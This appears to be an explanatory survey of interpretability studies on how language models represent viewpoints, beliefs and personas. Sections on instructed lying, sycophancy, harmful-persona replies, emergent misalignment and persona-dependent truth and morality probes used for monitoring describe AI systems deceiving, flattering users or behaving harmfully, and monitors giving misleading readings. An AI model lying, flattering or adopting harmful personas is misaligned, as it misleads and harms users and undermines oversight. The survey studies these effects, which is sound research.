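A direction that responds only to the topic would give a value near zero, because the letter would have the same effect whoever wrote it. A direction for the user's age should give a clearly positive value. The letter can contain the same first-person sentences in all four cases, so grammatical person can't explain the result.

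A second dataset could state the ages but make the user's age depend on two facts together. Half the conversations begin "Anna is twenty and Ruth is seventy", and the other half swap the ages. The user then writes either "I'm Anna" or "I'm Ruth", followed by "List three easy walks near Vienna". The user's age depends on an interaction, as the referent of "I" and "you" does, so a classifier that adds up weights for words and adjacent word pairs can't capture it. A more flexible classifier could memorise the four combinations, so the test conversations should use new names.

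The experimenter would measure activations at the end of the request for walks, which is identical in every conversation and contains no pronoun. If a direction fitted on the letters also separated the twenty-year-olds from the seventy-year-olds in these conversations, shared wording would be an unlikely explanation, because the two datasets have hardly any in common.

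## Another person's view of space and belief

The viewpoint that an answer calls for can change from one question to the next, unlike a user's age, which stays the same throughout a conversation. Suppose Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and a plant stands on Alice's left. A model asked which side the plant is on from Alice's point of view can repeat "left" from the description, but for Bob's point of view it has to work out that the answer is "right".

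Viewpoint-taking here means computing an answer that depends on another person's position or knowledge. It doesn't require a change of pronoun, since the two questions about the plant differ only in a name. Conversely, if Alice describes the scene herself ("I have a plant on my left"), the grammatical person changes, but the plant is still on Bob's right.

### Left and right across a table

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave chat models these two questions, with an object on either Alice's left or her right. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At each layer they took the activation at one token and calculated a centroid for "left" and another for "right", separately for the questions about Alice and those about Bob. "Left" always means Alice's left, the side given in the description. Each condition therefore has its own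 difference-of-means direction:

w(Alice) = μ(left, Alice) − μ(right, Alice)

w(Bob) = μ(left, Bob) − μ(right, Bob)

The two directions are nearly parallel in early layers and rotate apart in later ones. To measure this, the researchers calculate the cosine cᵢ between them at each layer i, then find the largest drop from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half:

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ), with i in the first half and j in the second

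The metric, r, runs from 0 (no rotation) to 2 (rotation from parallel to opposite). The researchers calculated it in the full activation space and used principal components only for illustration. Across 20 system prompts, r averaged 1.402 with a standard deviation of 0.026. If the directions start out exactly parallel, their lowest cosine is about −0.40 on average, an angle of 114 degrees, which is well short of opposite. For the other two models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, the paper includes plots of the cosines by layer but no values of r.

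### Rotation or two changing signals

Yang and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the model first represents left and right as described, then rotates that representation to produce the answer. But the cosines could look the same if no direction rotated.

Code the stated side as s = +1 for left and −1 for right, and the viewpoint as v = +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. The correct answer is then the product sv, just as the referent of "I" or "you" is the product of pronoun and role. The four centroids have the same form as those of the chat cells:

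μ(s, v) = m + sS + vV + svQ

Here S encodes the stated side, V encodes whose view the question asks for, and Q encodes the answer. Subtracting the centroids gives w(Alice) = 2(S + Q) and w(Bob) = 2(S − Q). If S and Q are orthogonal, the cosine between the two directions is

c = (|S|² − |Q|²) / (|S|² + |Q|²)

In early layers, the model has processed the word "left" or "right" but has not yet computed the answer, so Q is short and the cosine c is close to 1. In later layers, the activation has to determine the next word, so Q is long. c is 0 when S and Q are equally long, and about −0.40 when Q is one and a half times as long as S. c can fall smoothly across the layers even if S and Q change only in length, not direction.

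The researchers also excluded trials in which the model didn't follow the task instruction. In the remaining trials about Bob, the answer is the opposite of the stated side, so a negative cosine near the final layer is almost inevitable. The intermediate layers are more informative because they show where the answer begins to outweigh the description. An experimenter could test whether anything really rotates by estimating S and Q separately at each layer and comparing their directions across layers.

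### The same pattern in lying

A direction specific to perspective shouldn't behave this way in tasks that involve only one point of view. Yang and colleagues ran the same analysis on true and false statements, such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country", with system prompts that told the model to be helpful or to lie. In a third task, sycophancy, the user gave a wrong opinion and the system prompt told the model to agree. As a negative control, they compared questions the model reliably answered correctly with questions it usually got wrong.

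| Task | Prompt variants | Mean r (standard deviation) | p with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's view | 20 | 1.402 (0.026) | below 0.0001 |
| Instructed lying | 148 | 1.447 (0.235) | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 (0.122) | 0.632 |
| Wrong answers (control) | 20 | 0.881 (0.089) | 0.0003 |

Lying produced slightly more rotation than taking Bob's view, so the rotation isn't specific to perspective. It may appear in any task where the model has to reverse something it has read or knows, and the researchers interpret it this way too. The equation for the centroids predicts the same if the truth of the statement replaces the stated side and the instruction replaces the viewpoint.

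The evidence from sycophancy is weaker because, although its directions visibly diverge, shuffled labels often gave an r as large as 1.162. The negative control did reach significance, but the researchers distinguished it from the other tasks because its true and false statements separated less clearly and formed curves in the plots instead of lying along a line.

Two more variations of the task would help separate perspective from reversal. If Bob sat next to Alice, the question would still be about his view, but "left" would remain "left". If the question asked for the side opposite the one Alice sees, the answer would be reversed without a second viewpoint. A direction for perspective should be active in the first case but not in the second. Replacing "Bob" with "me" would also show whether the user's view has the same effect, which is the closest this task comes to testing grammatical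 person.

The researchers also looked for a causal link, but only for lying. They ran the model on an honest prompt and replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those heads' average outputs under instructions to lie. Attention heads are units in each layer that copy information between tokens. Replacing one head at a time usually had little or no effect. The few heads that mattered were mainly in layers 13 to 15, and replacing a handful of them together produced most of the shift towards a false answer and also increased the rotation. Replacing the same number of random heads changed almost nothing.

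Yang and colleagues suggest that the rotation and the false answer have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. This reading is sensible because these heads may carry the instruction to lie, in which case everything computed from that instruction would change together. Repeating the experiment with heads from the questions about Bob would show whether the two tasks share this mechanism.

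### What the barista believes

Beliefs also differ between people when one of them has missed something. The best-known experiment on how models represent this is in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. The story has two endings, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which Noor doesn't. A statement about the pitcher follows, with one label for whether it is true according to Noor, the protagonist, and another for whether it is true according to an all-knowing observer.

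| | "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True for both | False for both |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | True for the observer only | True for Noor only |

The "self" in the title is the observer. Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's labels as the model's own beliefs, but the stories are in the third person and never mention the model, so these labels only record what is true in the story.

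The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the output of each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the statement. Probes on many heads could predict the observer's label, and the best averaged 97.8 percent accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For the protagonist's label, probes on most heads performed at chance. The best averaged 78.3 percent, and the ten best heads were all in the same layer. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed a similar bias towards the observer.

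The protagonist's label is another product, since it matches the observer's label if Noor saw the swap and is the opposite if she didn't. As with the referent of "I" and "you", a score that only adds the two facts can get at most three of the four cells right, or 75 percent. Zhu and colleagues used 75 percent as the baseline for their significance tests, and the ten best heads passed it. These heads therefore seem to combine the two facts to some extent, but the highest accuracy, 78.3 percent, is only 3.3 percentage points above the baseline. The confidence intervals come from repeated splits of the same stories, so they probably understate how much the accuracy would vary with new stories.

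### Changing the answers about belief

The researchers next steered the most informative heads along each of three directions while the models answered questions about the protagonist's belief. The directions came from the probe for the protagonist, the probe for the observer, and a joint probe trained to tell all four cells apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the protagonist saw the change, when the protagonist missed it, and for both versions of the same story.

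| Edit | Mistral-7B: saw / missed / both | DeepSeek-7B: saw / missed / both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random direction | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Away from "true for the observer" | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist only" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The joint direction in the last row had by far the largest effect on questions about a missed event. In Mistral, it nearly doubled the share of stories with both answers correct. In DeepSeek, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points when the protagonist missed the event and fell by 10 when the protagonist saw it, but the share of stories with both answers correct rose only from 37 to 38 percent. The two accuracies after the edit were 63 and 74 percent, so the lowest possible share was 37 percent. The edit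 apparently pushed DeepSeek towards answering as if the protagonist had missed the event, whether or not that was true.

The joint probe also needs less information than the protagonist probe, because it can identify every cell from the observer's label and whether Noor saw the swap, without combining the two into a belief. "True for the protagonist only" could therefore be the sum of a direction for "this statement is false" and one for "she didn't see it". The protagonist's own direction can't be built this way, and steering along it had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the strong signal for the observer overpowered it. Both explanations fit the table, so the successful edit is weak evidence that the models represent what Noor believes.

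A transfer test supports them better. The researchers applied Mistral's joint direction, unchanged, to a different set of stories, ToMi. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar before Owen moves a belt, and no sentence states that she didn't see him do it. Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 63.8 to 71.0 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for a random direction. So the direction doesn't depend on the words "does not see", although it may still respond to the more general fact that someone missed an event.

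The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a follow-up that found the same imbalance between observer and protagonist. In that work, representations of belief improved with model size and instruction tuning. Representations of the observer's view were fairly stable, but those of other people's beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not have mattered.

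### The extension to video

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two models that process video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos of coloured triangles moving between three rooms. A yellow triangle watches a white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open. The white triangle then moves to the purple room. If the door is closed, the yellow triangle should still believe the white one is in the red room.

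Probes on many heads separated correct from incorrect examples, but in the closed-door stories they could have done so by detecting a mask. The correct examples showed the video from the yellow triangle's perspective, with everything beyond the door masked, while the incorrect ones showed the full video. The captions also state that the yellow triangle "cannot see anything happening outside the green room".

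Steering along the probes' directions improved the answers, though not to a high level. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the share of story pairs with both answers correct rose from 0.8 to 22.0 percent. For Qwen2-VL, the reported accuracy after steering is 60.4 percent with the door open, 97.4 percent with it closed and 31.2 percent for both. These figures can't all be right if they refer to the same pairs, because the first two imply at least 57.8 percent for both.

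### A belief or a cue about seeing

When Noor misses the swap, her story includes a sentence about it, and that same sentence makes her belief false. A probe for her belief might be responding to the sentence instead. Zhu and colleagues traced the strongest influences on the heads along the joint direction to words about the protagonist's wishes and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the protagonist noticed it. Anything that computes the belief would depend on all of these, but so would a mixture of simpler cues.

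Experiments on how models compute such answers suggest that the cue is one step in computing the belief. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the activations mark whether each character, container and drink came first or second, much like Zhou's addresses for facts in a list. The model stores the marks for a drink's character and container at the drink's token. When a question names a character and a container, attention uses their marks to find the mark of the right drink, then uses that mark to retrieve the drink.

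The researchers checked the second of these steps by replacing the last token's activation with one from a story that had the characters and containers in the opposite order and different drinks. Replacing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the other drink in the original story. Replacing it after layer 56 changed it to "tea", the answer to the other story. In the earlier layers, the activation therefore holds a pointer to a position in the story, which is replaced in the later layers by the word found there.

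If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates another mark that links Bob to Carla. It uses this mark to retrieve information about Carla's actions when working out what Bob believes. A probe that finds the mark would detect a cue about seeing, though the model uses that cue to compute the belief.

Beliefs that the text states directly provide a cleaner test, because they don't depend on anyone seeing anything. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared inferred beliefs with stated ones. In the inferred case, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. In the stated case, the text says "Anna believes the cup is blue". Switching which painter Carol sees changed the inferred belief in about 99 percent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about seeing left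 the stated belief unchanged in 100 percent of cases in Qwen and 95 percent in Mistral.

They then searched for a small set of directions that controls the answer, by replacing an activation's components along these directions with those from a text with another colour. Directions fitted on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74 to 97 percent of their full effect in models without chat training, so the directions must carry something other than a cue about seeing. They controlled answers about the cup's real colour almost as well, so they don't mark the colour as a belief and appear to store only the colour itself.

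A second set of directions, at the end of the question, distinguishes Anna's belief from reality. Replacing the components along these directions switched a model's answer from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and a separate set did the opposite. Each edit worked every time and never brought in a colour from the other text. Removing the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 96 percent to zero. The two sets are nearly orthogonal, with a largest cosine of 0.19 to 0.28 between them. For random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine would be about 0.08, so the two sets are more closely aligned than chance, at least if all dimensions vary equally.

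These results come from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters reading short texts about colours and materials. If longer stories work the same way, a model needn't store "Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk" while it reads. It can store information about the milk and the fact that she missed the swap, then combine them when asked for her view. That would fit the low accuracy of the 2024 probes for the protagonist, which read the activations after a statement about the milk, with no question about Noor.

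A small change to Noor's story would separate her belief from what she saw. Suppose she doesn't see the swap, but the coworker tells her about it afterwards. A probe that tracks her belief should then class "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" as true for her, while a probe that tracks only what she saw should class it as false.

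## How a persona changes the relations between concepts

A question about Noor's belief requires a model to take another person's viewpoint for a single answer. A persona prompt such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" requires it to do so throughout a conversation, whatever the subject. In the simplest account, the persona adds the same vector to every activation without changing how other concepts relate to each other. Alternatively, the persona may change those relations, so that "liberal" lies closer to "good" for one persona than for another.

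### One added vector or new relations

Let h(w) be the activation for a word w without a persona. On the first hypothesis, the activation under persona p is

h(w, p) = h(w) + v(p)

The centroid of any set of words then moves by v(p), so the centroids for two personas can lie far apart. But the difference between two words stays the same, because v(p) cancels. A concept axis, such as the one from "bad" to "good", is an average of such differences, so the axes and the cosines between them should be the same for every persona.

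The second hypothesis needs a further term that depends on both the word and the persona:

h(w, p) = h(w) + v(p) + i(w, p)

Suppose "liberal" lies at (2, 0) and "conservative" at (−2, 0), where the second coordinate measures how good something is. A persona moves them to (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their centroid is still (0, 0), but the axis from "conservative" to "liberal" changes from (4, 0) to (4, 2), and its cosine with the good direction rises from 0 to 0.45. Researchers therefore need to compare axis cosines to detect this change and centroids to detect v(p).

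The term i(w, p) is an interaction, like the one needed for the referent of "I" and "you". The two hypotheses can also hold at different layers, since a single vector added early could change how later, non-linear layers process "liberal".

### The Assistant Axis

The best-known direction for personas comes from *The Assistant Axis*, which covers Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt. Another model judged whether each reply played the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of the accepted replies. They did the same for replies that the model gave as itself, and defined the axis as

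a = μ(default) − μ(roles)

where μ(roles) is the mean of the vectors for fully played roles.

PCA gives better evidence than this difference of means because the researchers ran it on the role vectors without the default. The first component ran from characters like bard and ghost to roles like reviewer and consultant, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model. The default Assistant lay 3 percent of the range from one end of this component, compared with 27 to 50 percent from the nearer end of the other nine leading components.

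Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When a prompt gave Qwen the role of an economist and the user asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, the answer became that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Without steering, prompts that assign a harmful persona produced harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced that rate.

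The researchers also tried an edit that acts only when an activation drifts too far from the Assistant:

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis and τ is a threshold. If h · v is below τ, the edit raises it to τ; otherwise nothing changes. Applying the edit at several layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability. The models also drift away from the Assistant end of the axis without a persona prompt. In simulated conversations, they stayed near that end during coding and writing but moved away when users described emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

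Some of this structure predates chat training. When the researchers added the axis to base models, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists, consultants and similar helpers.

These results fit the first hypothesis, since one vector changes how a model behaves across many subjects. They don't count against the second, because averaging over 240 questions removes most of what a persona does to any particular concept, so the role vectors contain v(p) and almost nothing of i(w, p). The role vectors also reflect the text of the replies. Activations measured on a bard's verse would differ from those on a review even if the model had no representation of either character.

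### One Assistant or one for each language

The direction of the Assistant persona varies by language, which suggests that the persona isn't a single vector. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

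Noise explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili axes. Two separate extractions of the axis had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the true axes were identical, noise of this size would give an expected cosine of √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93, between the two languages. The observed cosine was 0.378, which is still far above the level for random directions, so the axes share a component.

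Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Their axes were also longer, meaning the default Assistant lay further from the played roles. Chinese was an exception, with the longest axis but a cosine with English of only 0.62. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Chinese training data may have given the Assistant a component related to following rules, but they couldn't inspect those data. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, so errors in them may account for some of the differences, especially in languages with little text.

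The effect on behaviour was much smaller than the geometry would suggest. When a prompt assigned it a harmful character, the model gave useful help with 51 percent of harmful requests, averaged over nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 23 percent at the highest strength. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did. The component that the languages share therefore seems to produce most of the steering effect. The English threshold for the conditional edit transfers less well. In all 30 other languages, the average default activation lies below it, so the edit would tend to alter ordinary replies.

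### Personas as additions to the Assistant

A persona may also build on the Assistant instead of replacing it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three settings in Gemma-3-4B: the default Assistant, four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories with characters. They measured features at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, at "you" in the message and at "I" in the reply. They counted a feature as present in a setting if its share of activation there was at least half of its largest share in any setting.

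At layers 9, 17 and 22 of the 34-layer model, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the personas but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. Personas and story characters both write "I", so the first-person pronoun can't explain this difference. The role probably matters more, because only the personas answer the user.

The personas became more distinct with depth. Of the features that passed the study's filters, those that introduce a subject such as teaching or machinery rose from 2 at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22. This suggests that a persona consists of an Assistant core with additions, though the method could hardly have revealed any other structure. A sparse autoencoder uses the same directions for every persona, and Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were active at a token between turns in fewer than 40 percent of samples. That filter would usually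 remove any effect the janitor persona has on one particular concept.

### Political personas and 9,493 words

An experimenter has to compare many concepts under each persona to detect the interaction. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B with four system prompts. One told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat, one as an American conservative Republican, and one as a helpful AI assistant. The fourth was empty.

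The researchers put each of 9,493 common words into five short prompts, such as a question about what the word means to the model. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the five. They also built 33 axes, including good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, and calculated each one separately under each system prompt as the mean difference over ten pairs of opposite words. The main results come from layer 24 of 32.

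The researchers measured each word's cosine with each axis, then correlated these values across words. Without a system prompt, a word's closeness to "liberal" was almost unrelated to its closeness to "good" (a correlation of 0.02). The correlation rose to 0.21 with the helpful assistant prompt and to 0.75 with the liberal persona. With the conservative persona the relation reversed, and words closer to "conservative" were also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.79.

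The cosines between the axes changed in the same way. The cosine between the liberal and good axes was near zero without a prompt, 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. Adding the same vector to every activation would leave these cosines unchanged, because the vector would cancel out of each axis. The first hypothesis therefore can't fully explain the persona's effect at this layer.

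Some of these changes could come from the model matching words with its instructions. The prompt contains the phrase "liberal Democrat", so words like "liberal" may move towards everything the persona would say about itself. That could account for the change in the liberal–conservative axis, which was by far the largest. Word matching is a less convincing explanation for changes in axes that the prompt doesn't mention. The conservative persona aligned "hard" with "good" (a cosine of 0.29), while under the liberal persona the two were unrelated (0.02). "Collective" had a cosine of 0.35 with "strong" under the liberal persona and close to zero under the conservative one.

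Most of the geometry did not change, however. Across the 528 pairs formed by the 33 axes, the average difference in cosine between the two political personas was 0.10. Averaging activations over all tokens after the system prompt, instead of using only the last one, halved the average difference to 0.05 but left the pattern of differences nearly identical. At the last token the model is preparing its reply, so some of the change may reflect what the persona is about to say about a word.

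### Other models and partisan text

Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar reorganisation in seven more models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the conservative persona's 528 cosines from the liberal persona's. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, these differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models.

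The researchers also checked whether the differences match the way partisans write. They trained separate sets of word2vec vectors on 69 million words each of liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, and built the same 33 axes from each set. The differences between the two sets correlated with the differences between the personas, at 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 on average across the eight models. The personas therefore seem to draw on associations that differ between liberal and conservative texts.

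Both correlations may depend heavily on the liberal–conservative axis, which is in 32 of the 528 pairs. In Llama, its cosines changed far more than any others. Recalculating the correlations without those pairs would show how much of the match comes from other concepts. The researchers also chose the word2vec settings after trying several configurations, which may have raised the match with partisan text somewhat.

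### Steering under a persona

If the model uses a different geometry for each persona, steering it along one axis should affect its judgements on another in a way that depends on the persona. For example, if "feminine" aligns with "good" under the liberal persona and with "bad" under the conservative one, steering towards "feminine" should make the liberal persona's ratings more favourable and the conservative persona's less favourable.

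Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by asking the model whether it associates a word more with, say, "good" or "bad", and measuring the log odds of the two answers. They then added a vector along another axis to the last token's activation, with a third of that activation's length. They did this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes and averaged each pair's effect on the log odds over 1,000 words. The table gives the correlation between these effects and the cosines between axes.

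| Cosines taken from | Effects under the liberal persona | Effects under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own geometry predicted the steering effects best, but the opposite persona's did almost as well, which is further evidence that the two geometries have much in common. Subtracting the conservative persona's values from the liberal persona's compares them more directly. The differences in cosine predicted the differences in steering effects with a correlation of 0.69.

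Part of this match may come from the steering vectors themselves. If the researchers steered each persona along its own version of an axis, the two personas received different vectors. If the liberal persona's "feminine" vector has a component along the good direction, adding it will raise ratings of goodness even if later layers process both personas the same way. Adding the same vector under both personas would show whether the later layers also respond differently.

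The opposite edit would connect the two hypotheses. An experimenter could calculate v(p) as the average difference in activations between the liberal and empty prompts at an early layer, then add it to the activations in a run without a persona. If the cosines at layer 24 changed as they do with the liberal prompt, a single vector would be enough to start the reorganisation.

### Truth and morality probes under a persona

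Developers who monitor a model with probes usually assume that a direction for truth means the same thing in every context. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on two uncontroversial datasets, without a system prompt. One contained 9,192 true and false statements based on Wikipedia, and the other contained 8,000 acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as "I lied to my supervisor that I was sick". They used three kinds of classifier, based on the full activation, on eight sparse autoencoder features, and on hand-picked words such as "true" and "false". On held-out examples, all three scored 94 to 99 percent for truth and about 99 percent for morality.

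Under the political personas, the probes stayed accurate on uncontroversial examples, except that the accuracy of the autoencoder probe for truth fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. The researchers then applied the probes to claims and actions on which they expected liberals and conservatives to disagree. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the full-activation probe gave a median probability of truth of 86 percent without a prompt and 98 percent under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median for these claims was well below 50 percent for all three probes. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability that the action was acceptable was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one.

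This test counts against the first hypothesis without relying on the axes. Adding v(p) to every activation would shift every claim's truth score from a linear probe by the same amount. But in Llama, moving from the liberal to the conservative persona lowered the scores of liberal claims and raised those of conservative ones. The probe's direction was fixed, so the statements must have moved relative to it. The other models showed the same pattern, with some exceptions, and in Gemma 3 4B one probe's scores moved significantly in the opposite direction.

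The probe readings also matched what the model said. Even with a conservative persona, Llama rarely denied climate change, and the probes still classified many conservative claims as false. A probe score at the end of the prompt may therefore reflect the answer the persona is about to give, without showing whether the model has kept its usual estimate of the truth.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less movement with historical personas. They had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin and used probes to score false statements that each person would have believed, such as the claim that an aether transmits light. Prompting made the model adopt the character's identity in every test but had little effect on its representation of truth. Even fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies moved the statements' scores by only 0.05,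 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because Sturgeon and colleagues also found an interaction. Their personas lowered the scores of false statements in general, but for all 15 historical personas, the scores of statements the character would have believed fell by less. Sturgeon and colleagues measured activations at the end of the statement, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues measured them just before the reply, where the persona's effect is largest. The statements also differ in how settled they are. For a modern model, the aether is settled, like the Wikipedia facts that the political personas barely affected, but many partisan claims are open to dispute. Testing both sets of statements under both kinds of persona, at both tokens, would show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

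Training can affect a model more deeply than a prompt can. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This fine-tuning moved false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale in Llama.

### Where in the model personas separate

In Llama 3.1 8B, the opposite correlations for the two political personas appeared about halfway through the layers and then grew stronger. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025), found that personas separated later. They compared 14 personas in three 32-layer models and found large differences only in the final third of the layers.

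The two studies measured different things, however. Cintas and colleagues had the models read statements that someone with a given trait or belief would or wouldn't agree with, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much" for extraversion, but didn't ask them to adopt a persona. The result shows where a model distinguishes the content of such statements. Kozlowski and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the system prompt.

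The 2025 study's measure, the distance between centroids, also favours late layers. Activations generally get longer in later layers, so this distance grows even if the groups overlap just as much. For agreeableness in Llama 3, it rose from 0.40 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last. The silhouette score, which compares distances between groups with distances within them, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. By that score, the statements were already fairly well separated in the early layer, where much of the difference probably comes from their wording.

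| Study | What differs between the texts | Measure | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues | The persona in the system prompt | Correlations and cosines | From the middle onwards |
| Cintas and colleagues | The statement being read | Distances and cluster scores | Final third |

Personas therefore don't separate at any single layer. A model could distinguish a liberal statement from a conservative one early on and only later evaluate it as the persona would, much as the answer about Bob's left or right emerges after the description. Comparing the two processes would require testing the 2025 statements under the political prompts with a measure that doesn't depend on the length of the activations.

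### The case for a curved space of personas

So far, researchers have treated a persona's own contribution as a vector that they can add, average or compare by cosine. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue that personas lie on a curved surface, so the distance between two of them runs along that surface rather than in a straight line, just as a flight from London to Tokyo follows the curve of the Earth.

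The researchers gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 persona descriptions and 40 questions. For each persona, they averaged the activations at the end of the replies and subtracted the activations produced with a neutral prompt. By two estimates, the resulting vectors vary along 15 to 23 dimensions. The researchers linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and defined the distance between any two personas as the length of the shortest path through these links. In the full version of this measure, a step counts as longer if it goes in a direction in which nearby personas rarely vary.

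Each test of the distances used three personas, two that behave alike and one that behaves differently. A good measure should put the similar pair closer together, and guessing would be right half the time. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical.

| Distance | What it allows for | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Straight lines | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | Straight lines, with each direction rescaled by its variance | 64.3% |
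| Isomap | Paths through neighbours | 65.8% |
| Full method | Paths through neighbours, with local rescaling | 68.2% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the gain from the second row to the third to curvature. But paths through neighbours are longer than straight lines in a flat space too. Suppose we draw 2,000 points from a normal distribution in a flat 20-dimensional space and link each to its nearest 100. Two typical points are 6.3 apart and have no direct link, so the path between them must go through a third point. The point nearest their midpoint is about 3 away from it, which makes each of the two steps about 4.3 long. The path is about 1.4 times as long as the straight line. In the study, the most common ratios were between 1.15 and 1.25.

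The researchers ran two controls for such artefacts. First, they compared personas in equally crowded regions and found that the estimated curvature still differed between professional and fictional personas. This rules out local density as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out clustering. In a flat space with several clusters, this kind of estimate tends to be positive inside a cluster and negative along the links between clusters, and the professional personas did form clusters. Second, they ran the method on a sphere and a rolled-up sheet, where its distances correlated with the true ones at 0.86 to 0.94. This shows that the method can recover curvature where it exists, but they didn't report what it finds in flat data.

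Steering a model halfway along the straight line between two very different personas often produced replies that contradicted themselves. Their average consistency was 0.43, compared with 0.66 on the curved path. This advantage doesn't require curvature either. The curved path passes close to real personas, and a model may play these characters well because their vectors resemble ones that real descriptions produce, whatever the shape of the space. Between a gentle paediatrician and an aggressive trial lawyer, for example, the curved path produced a calm professional who defended their work with evidence. In Llama, a simpler path that went directly from one real persona to the next, without smoothing, achieved about two-thirds of the gain in consistency.

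Even a truly curved arrangement would be compatible with the first hypothesis. Xu and colleagues represent each persona by one vector averaged over 40 questions, so curvature would describe how the vectors v(p) are arranged and wouldn't show that any persona changes the relations between other concepts. To rule out a flat arrangement, they would need to run the whole method on artificial personas generated in a flat space with the same variances and clusters as the real ones. If the artificial personas showed the same long paths and uneven curvature, a linear account would explain those findings equally well.
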